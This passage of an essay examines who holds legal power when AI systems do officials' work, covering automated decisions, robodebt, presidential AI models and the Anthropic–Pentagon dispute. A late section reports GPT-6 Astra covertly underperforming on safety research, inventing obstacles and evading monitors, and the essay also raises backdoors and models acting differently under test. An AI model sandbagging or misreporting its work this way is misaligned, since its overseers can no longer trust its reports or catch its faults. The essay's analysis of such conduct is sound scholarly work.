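These conditions rule out less automation than they first appear to. A German town could automate the two-exit rule if a law permitted it, because a café with one exit must be refused. The town might argue that it may also automate a rule requiring "adequate" exits, even if two competent officers would disagree about what is adequate. German lawyers use "discretion" for a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, and they recognise a margin of assessment only where the courts accept the authority's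 own judgment, as with the marking of some examinations. A German court might well decide for itself what "adequate" means, and the rule would then leave the authority neither discretion in this sense nor a margin of assessment.

Under section 155 of Germany's Fiscal Code, tax offices may assess people automatically unless there is reason for an official to look at the case. A taxpayer can create such a reason by filling in a free-text field on the return. This partly answers the complaint that an algorithm with fixed inputs cannot consider a new argument, because a taxpayer who has one can move the case from the algorithm to an official.

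Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2018, is the plainest of these laws. Section 28 allows a decision to be made by one official, by several together, or automatically, and it does not exclude discretionary cases. By listing all three in the same sentence, the section seems to treat automation as another way for an authority to organise its work.

Automating decisions was harder for Swedish municipalities, because the Local Government Act allowed elected boards to delegate decisions only to committees, board members and employees, and a program is none of these. The town of Trelleborg nevertheless began automating decisions on social assistance in 2017. Parliament changed the law in 2022 to let boards use automated decisions. Until then, a Swedish town that wanted software to issue café permits could have faced much the same objection as the British tax authority, that the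 law had given the power to people and not to software.

European data protection law adds another condition in both countries. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation generally protects people from decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest "solely" on automated processing. A national law may allow such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. Britain, which kept this article when it left the European Union, relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. That act treats a decision as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it.

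### Where each pattern leaves the legal power

The table applies the three patterns to a town that uses an AI system to read plans and answer applicants.

| Pattern | Examples | The licensing officer's legal power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The machine is a tool | Diella, according to the Constitutional Court | She has it, and the applicant's position changes only when she uses it |
| The output counts as an official act | Australian migration law, British social security law | She has it, and the system's output counts as her use of it |
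| The output is no decision | *Pintarich*, *Khan Properties* | She has it, but nobody has used it |

Germany and Sweden fit the second row only loosely. Their laws attribute an automated decision to the authority, without having to treat it as a particular officer's decision. Of these laws, theirs come closest to separating an office's power from human officeholders. But the authority already existed, people run it, and the law gives the program no power of its own.

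If the system is a tool, the officer must use her own judgment where the by-law gives her discretion. English and Australian courts have long held that an official may not simply follow someone else's instructions when the law leaves the choice to her. An applicant could try to apply this rule to an officer who signs every draft unread. He would have difficulty proving that she hadn't read them, since her signature looks the same whether she reads a draft or not.

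When a system's output counts as the officer's act, her signature no longer matters. This fits poorly with Hohfeld's "volitional control", because the officer controls whether the system runs but does not will each refusal. Private law has accepted something similar for decades. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English court held that the owner of an automatic car park made a contract with a driver whom no employee had met. Lord Denning reasoned that the owner made his offer by holding the machine out as ready to take the money. Setting up a machine can therefore satisfy the law's need for volition, at least when the machine does what its owner expected. This reasoning is harder to apply to an AI system that refuses a café's application for a reason nobody foresaw.

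Holding that a machine's output is not a decision keeps legal power tied to human judgment, but whether the person affected gains or loses is then a matter of luck. Khan Properties escaped a penalty, while Mr Pintarich lost a waiver he had paid for. A town could benefit from its own carelessness by honouring automated refusals and disowning any permits it regretted. Courts have other doctrines that prevent some of this, but legislatures that have faced the problem have mostly chosen to pass a rule attributing the machine's output to an official or agency.

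### Debts that people did not owe

An attribution rule does not make a decision lawful, and it gives little idea of who affects what happens to people. Australia's "robodebt" scheme best illustrates both limits.

From 2015 the Australian government used an automated system to look for welfare overpayments. Entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only income for the year. The system spread that income evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had correctly reported earning nothing. Unless she could disprove this with old payslips, she might receive a demand for money she did not owe.

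In 2019 Deanna Amato, a recipient, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The government conceded that averaging alone could not establish that she owed anything, and the court declared the same. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about A$721 million on some 470,000 debts. A royal commission later condemned the scheme and recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The government began consulting on that framework in late 2024.

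Throughout the scheme, Australian social security law included an attribution rule that could make a program's decision count as the secretary's. But the secretary had no legal power to raise a debt without evidence, so the program had none either. For years, people still paid because they feared debt collectors or the government took their tax refunds, and most could not have known that the calculation was unlawful.

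Under the replacement test, a different secretary who kept the same system would have sent out much the same demands, whereas changing the averaging formula would have removed most of them. That points to whoever chose the formula and whoever insisted on keeping it, but applying the attribution rule would identify neither of them. The royal commission had to work through years of ministers' and officials' documents to identify them.

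The Albanian case raises the same difficulty. According to the court, the prime minister is responsible for Diella, but the staff of the National Agency for Information Society can alter the system. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials of that agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The accusations concern the agency's own tenders and do not show that anyone tampered with Diella. Still, according to Alfapress's summary of *New York Times* reporting, they have led people to ask whether a developer could make such a system overlook certain evidence of corruption. Anyone who could do that would have considerable power over public contracts without holding a ministerial title or signing the award.

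Courts can sometimes treat a machine's output as a decision even when a person formally makes the final one. In 2023, SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, argued before the European Union's Court of Justice that it made no decisions because the banks that bought its scores decided whether to lend. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned private lending, but the article also applies to public authorities. An applicant whose permit was refused by an officer relying heavily on an AI system's draft could argue that producing the draft was itself an automated decision. He would first need evidence of how the officer worked, because a rule attributing the decision to someone cannot establish how heavily she relied on the draft.

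Governments rarely publish such evidence. American federal agencies have to list their uses of AI in a public inventory, and for 2024 they reported more than 1,700, over twice as many as the year before. They identified more than 200 that could affect people's rights or safety. These figures give only a rough idea of the scale, because they are two years old and count systems instead of decisions. A program that summarises meetings counts as much as one that sorts millions of claims. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to treat an AI system as "high-impact" when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with legal or other significant effects. This definition is close to a test of real authority. To apply it properly, an agency would have to record how often its officials depart from the system's recommendations.

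## Whose power is it when an AI system does an official's work?

Besides measuring how often its officials depart from an AI system's recommendations, an agency that kept complete records could rerun last year's cases with one thing altered and count the decisions that change. This is the replacement test, and it works better on AI systems than on people because an officer may remember a file she has already seen.

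### Ten thousand claims

Suppose a national benefits office pays people who are too ill to work and receives 10,000 claims a year. An AI system decides each claim, and an attribution rule makes its decisions count as the minister's. To qualify, claimants must have an income below a fixed limit and "serious difficulty" in working. The income limit and the medical evidence settle 7,000 claims, of which the system grants 4,500 and refuses 2,500. The other 3,000 depend on what counts as serious difficulty, and the system grants half of them, bringing the total granted to 6,000. The table shows what might happen if the office ran the same claims again after a single change.

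| What changes | Claims granted | Decisions that change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new minister takes over and leaves the instructions alone | 6,000 | 0 |
| The minister tells the system to refuse when in doubt | 5,100 | 900 |
| Parliament lowers the income limit | 4,800 | 1,200 |
| Another company takes over the contract and runs the same model | 6,000 | 0 |
| The supplier updates the model, which now skims long medical files | 5,300 | 700 |
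| The office switches to a different model with the same instructions | 6,000 | 1,200 |

Replacing the minister changes none of the outcomes, but whoever is minister can change 900 of them with one instruction. Weber defined power as a chance of getting one's way, so the 900 is the better guide to how much power comes with her position. The supplier's two rows follow the same pattern, since a new company running the same model changes nothing, but any company that can update the model can deprive 700 people of benefits, perhaps only to save on computing costs.

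The change in the last row would be easy to miss in practice because the annual total stays the same. The new model refuses 600 claimants whom the old one would have paid and pays 600 whom the old one would have refused, so 1,200 people get a different answer. If all of them come from the doubtful claims, the new model has reversed two-fifths of those decisions. Somebody at the ministry chose the new model, but if she could not predict which claimants it would favour, she had little control over the results.

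These figures don't measure shares of power. If Parliament had cut the limit by less, fewer decisions would have changed, and one change can alter the effect of another. If the model found fewer claims doubtful, the minister's instruction might change 300 decisions instead of 900, although her right to give it would be the same. A real system may also answer differently when it reads the same file twice, so the office would first have to rerun the claims with nothing altered to see how many decisions change by chance.

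### One president in every office

The minister in this example commands one office, while an American president is in charge of some 400 agencies and nearly 3 million employees. In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office and "nothing will happen". *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that such practical limits have restrained presidents more than the Constitution has, and that AI could remove these limits.

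Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, describes five ways in which AI could strengthen a president. Four would let a president do more. AI-driven emergencies would justify wider powers, automated enforcement would catch every breach of the law, government messages would drown out other speech, and secret military systems would act too fast for anyone to review. The fifth would give the president more control over officials. The White House could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, then require every agency to check its memos and recommendations with the model. Staff would periodically show the president a sample of the model's decisions and correct it where it had gone wrong. Even the most diligent president has had time for only 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could also supply a presidential opinion on smaller matters such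 as wetlands permits and organic labels.

The president's legal control over officials has also grown. Congress had given the five members of the Federal Trade Commission seven-year terms and allowed the president to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025, Donald Trump dismissed the two Democratic members because keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the restriction was unconstitutional. They reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, that officers who carry out the law help him use it, and that he can answer to the people for them only if he can remove them at will. They overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent protecting independent agencies, but did not decide whether the Federal Reserve is an exception. Justice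 Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that neither the people, Congress nor the Constitution had given the president this power (Schonfeld, 2026, *Supreme Court strengthens Trump’s firing power at independent agencies*).

On the majority's reasoning in *Slaughter*, a commissioner's power was never really her own but came from the presidency. This resembles the reductive view, but it reduces many offices to one office rather than reducing an office to a person. Trump will lose all of that power when his term ends, and the next president will have it.

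The ruling probably applies to officials who decide individual claims. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the Congressional Research Service expects it to apply to commission-style agencies whose executive powers include adjudicating claims. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the majority had made no exception for civil service protections, although other precedents still protect ordinary federal workers.

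Dismissal is a clumsy way to control officials, since a president must first find out what an official has done, and the official's replacement may do the same. Suppose the benefits minister told human caseworkers to refuse doubtful claims, and some of them thought the instruction cruel and kept finding reasons to pay. The instruction might then change only 500 decisions, instead of the 900 it would change if an AI system did the caseworkers' work. The minister therefore gains control over 400 more decisions by using the AI system, even though her legal power is the same in both cases.

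Reluctant officials can also protect the public. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) point out that federal employees are legally protected if they refuse to break the law and may be prosecuted under a later president if they break it. Some also tell the press or Congress what they have seen, as with the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison. Unless the law requires otherwise, the government will probably buy AI systems that obey orders and keep secrets. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Weber, who recognised that a bureaucracy is partly independent of its political masters. But human officials, including those in Prussian town halls under the Nazis, have carried out terrible orders often enough that their reluctance is an unreliable safeguard.

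Sharing a model can also weaken offices that are supposed to check one another. Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses 500 people and all of them appeal. If the appeals board decides independently and misses a fifth of the mistakes, 100 people are still without their money. An ombudsman who reviews those cases and also misses a fifth would leave 20. But if all three rely on the same model, and the refusals happened because it always misreads a certain kind of medical report, all 500 refusals stand after both reviews. The board could regain some independence by telling the model to search for errors, but that would not help with an error the model cannot detect.

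If the model also reflects the president's preferences, the offices have a second reason to agree. A president who supplies the model does not need to take over the work of lower offices, because he influences the answers in all of them while each keeps its legal powers.

A government may be unable to build some of this. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein how a model could learn the wishes of a president whose wishes are unstable. His example was a second American strike on a boat near Venezuela in September 2025. Trump had said he would not have wanted it, but Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have ordered it himself if he expected no trouble afterwards. It is hard to know what a model should have learned when a president's own statement differs from an informed guess about his wishes.

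Rozenshtein answered that a model only has to follow a president's wishes better than human subordinates do, and that it would matter most in routine business that nobody close to the president has time to watch. He accepted that the government might not manage the complete system within three to five years, but he gave an example, close to the invented benefits office, that he thought would be fairly easy to build. A model would score every asylum application, and a president could adjust it to refuse everyone or to be as generous as he liked.

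Showing the president a sample of decisions would be a weak check on such a model. If the benefits minister reads 50 of her system's 10,000 decisions, and 1% of the 10,000 go against her wishes, there is a 60% chance that she will see none of those 100 cases.

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an army lawyer, disagrees with Rozenshtein. DiNapoli expects presidents to gain more by bringing information up to a single model in the Oval Office than by sending copies of their opinions down to the agencies. John F. Kennedy, for instance, could have asked such a model to assess his options during the Cuban missile crisis. DiNapoli would build the model from several AI agents, each with its own data, so that a fact invented by one would not spread to the rest.

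This model would free a president from depending on his cabinet, but he might come to depend on the model instead, much as Weber's amateur depends on experts. DiNapoli asks whether a president may defer to a machine so far that he no longer exercises independent judgment. Some presidential acts cannot be delegated. For example, the Office of Legal Counsel has concluded that only the president may decide whether to approve a bill. But a president who signs whatever the model recommends would satisfy that rule, at least formally.

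An article in The UnPopulist criticises the view behind *Slaughter* that all authority starts at the top and subordinates only carry out orders. It draws on the economist Herbert Simon, who observed that people lower down often know more than those who command them, so authority in practice often flows upwards. Studying a president's speeches, for example, doesn't teach anyone how to handle a disease outbreak. A general-purpose model might have both the medical knowledge and the president's preferences, but its instructions would still have to specify which should prevail when they conflict.

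Someone who holds the reductive view can say that all this power belongs to a human being, and that a model carrying a president's wishes into an agency is a tool, like the telegraph Abraham Lincoln used to direct his generals. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith he was happy to describe AI as the next step in that history. This view seems right when a president wants fewer people to get asylum and adjusts a model accordingly. It is less convincing for organic labels. If the president has never thought about them, the model is only predicting what he would think, and whoever decided how to weigh an old speech against a recent post may have influenced the prediction more than he did.

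### The company that can change the model

In 2026 the Pentagon became worried about the influence of a company that supplied it with AI. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the dispute began when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with the company and began removing Claude from its systems.

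Anthropic challenged the designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, and lost two to one on 25 September 2026 (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He also raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (quoted in Reuters, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

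These dangers differ in who would be acting. If Anthropic altered Claude to stop a military operation, people at the company would have decided to interfere. Claude could also shut down because of limits already in its design, in which case perhaps nobody would have intended the shutdown to happen at that moment.

The court accepted that the department's fear was reasonable, a much weaker finding than that Anthropic had interfered with anything. It also treated balancing the risks from new technology as the secretary's responsibility. By contrast, a federal judge in California had struck down a parallel designation under another law in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's views.

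The September ruling may not last either. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to do so.

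Anthropic holds no government office and has no legal power to command a soldier. The department was worried about the kind of power the benefits supplier has when it updates a model and changes 700 decisions. This is social power, which an attribution rule would not reveal because the decisions would still count as the minister's.

There are people behind this power too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the department's terms, and engineers at the company decide how Claude works. Any supplier can refuse to sell, and a customer can go elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued similarly that the government could choose not to buy a model that did not meet its needs.

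That limits the supplier's power, but leaving a supplier takes time. Anthropic pointed out that the department wanted it to keep providing Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use the model. A software company may also be able to change a model that its customer already relies on, whereas a rifle maker cannot redesign rifles already in an armoury. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how anyone could be confident that a government system contains no hidden "backdoor" that would make it misbehave under certain conditions.

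So this case is consistent with the reductive view, but the people who hold power on that view are not the people legally responsible for military decisions. Their power also does not belong to them personally. If Amodei resigned, the next chief executive would have the same control over Claude, as Weber would have expected of a position in a private firm.

### An official who disagrees

In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber wrote that a good official who thinks an order is wrong tells his superior so. If she insists, he carries it out conscientiously, "exactly as if the order agreed with his own conviction". Weber thought the whole apparatus would fall apart without this self-denial.

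OpenAI described nearly the opposite behaviour in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026. Its staff had seen the model GPT-6 Astra drop working solutions and make up obstacles during some AI safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it presented the work as research into making AI more capable. This is a replacement test in which only the stated purpose of the work changes, and the score is more than a third lower for safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap, so the tasks alone cannot explain Astra's.

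The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI accepted that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. Weber's official objects and then does the work properly, whereas GPT-6 Astra did the work badly without saying so. It was closer to the Prussian officials who ignored Frederick the Great's decrees against serfdom. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. In the benefits office, a model that did fraud checks badly for similar reasons might leave the minister thinking that fraud was rare.

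A sceptic can answer that a model has no will to carry out, and that poor work under certain conditions is a defect, like a scale that sticks in cold weather. People at OpenAI trained the model and can retrain or withdraw it. This is a good argument about who should fix the problem, but it is less helpful for deciding whose power was at work, because OpenAI wanted the research done. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, and the company did not find the exact cause.

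The most defensible reductive answer is probably that nobody exercised power here. The changes to 1,200 decisions when the benefits office switches models may be accidents. But a model that scores lower depending on the purpose of the work, and invents excuses, resembles a person resisting more than a sticking scale does. Still, lower scores on one set of tasks don't establish that the model had a lasting aim of its own.

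### Obeying whoever has the role

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave in its *Model Spec*, and Anthropic does the same in its constitution. Both documents rank instructions by the role of whoever gives them. In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product with the model, and then those of the user. A sentence in a document or on a web page has no authority by default, even if it is phrased as an order. If a claimant's medical file contained the words "approve this claim", the AI system handling the claim should treat them as part of the evidence.

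Anthropic ranks itself first, then "operators" (the businesses and other organisations that build on Claude), and then users. In the January 2026 version of the constitution, someone's place in the ranking depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are, and Anthropic explicitly allows another AI to fill the role. When one copy of Claude directs others, it is an operator or user to them, and what they send back counts as information, not instructions.

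Suppose a human manager at the benefits office assigns files to ten copies of such a model, and the office then replaces her with an eleventh copy. Under Anthropic's rules, the other ten should keep following instructions from the manager's position. Unlike in Weber's offices, the successor is an AI system, but the role still keeps its authority over those below it.

Anthropic's reason for putting itself first also resembles Weber's legal-rational authority. The company argues that current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not that it has special wisdom, and it gives the final say on safety to its official decision-making processes. An employee who bypassed those processes would not have the same standing, just as the licensing officer has no power over permits outside her official role.

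The two companies' rules also cover disagreement. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to refuse openly, as a conscientious objector would, but not to withhold effort secretly. OpenAI asks its models either to do their best or to indicate where they are falling short. GPT-6 Astra therefore broke its maker's published rules. Such documents record what a company intends and are weak evidence of what its models do.

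There is a strong case for the reductive view here. Employees of the two companies wrote the rankings, trained the models to follow them and can revise them. The eleventh model directs the other ten only because people at the benefits office put it in that position. The ten models' obedience is also not evidence that claimants or caseworkers would accept orders from the eleventh. Still, the immediate instruction comes from a position that no human holds, and anyone trying to predict what the ten models will do needs to know about that position.

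### Approving a system like a nominee

If one AI system can do the work of a whole department, its design may matter as much as the choice of the department's head. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) therefore proposes a procedure that loosely resembles the Senate's confirmation of senior officers. Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. It would ban AI for these purposes by default, except for narrow systems and for development and testing. To use a particular system, the president would have to send Congress a detailed proposal describing the technology, the test results, and who could operate the system and for what purposes. Congress could demand changes before voting on an ordinary law to allow that deployment. Officials who wilfully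 broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

O'Keefe argues that no legislature can write rules in advance for everything an AI system might do. AI companies' own rules for their models combine firm prohibitions with guidance about good character, which would make a poor statute. But senators already judge character when they question a nominee about past conduct, and O'Keefe thinks Congress could assess a particular system in a similar way.

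One objection is that Congress is gridlocked and lacks technical knowledge. O'Keefe takes this seriously and suggests a new congressional office of AI experts, with separate staff for each party. Under a default ban, gridlock would stop risky deployments, but it would also stop useful ones. The article in The UnPopulist accuses the current Senate of failing to block plainly unqualified nominees, and a Congress that approves people out of party loyalty might approve software for the same reason.

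The president may also resist. Rozenshtein warns that presidents can veto limits on their own power, interpret them narrowly or use secrecy rules to hide a system. After *Slaughter*, a president might argue that Congress cannot interfere with how he directs his subordinates, including AI systems. That argument is not obviously right, because the Court left intact the Senate's power to reject nominees, and O'Keefe's plan would similarly let Congress reject a system without forcing one on the president.

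The benefits office would probably need no approval, because O'Keefe wants to leave many agencies free to use AI and concentrate on powers that threaten the constitutional order and are hard to remedy afterwards. An office can later pay a claimant it wrongly refused, but nobody can give back a year wrongly spent in prison. Still, thousands of people a year would have only the ordinary appeals, and the appeals board might be using the same model.

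The comparison with appointments is weakest after approval, because a supplier can change a model overnight, while a confirmed officer remains roughly the person the senators questioned. O'Keefe would have Congress specify which changes are allowed, such as security fixes, and which need a new vote, such as adapting the system to a riskier use. The update that made 700 claimants lose their benefits might pass as routine maintenance. A limit based on results would be more likely to catch it. After every update, the office could rerun a fixed set of old claims and seek fresh approval if more than 1% of the decisions changed. That would work only if the model handled test files as it handles real ones, but GPT-6 Astra's scores depended on what OpenAI told it the work was for.
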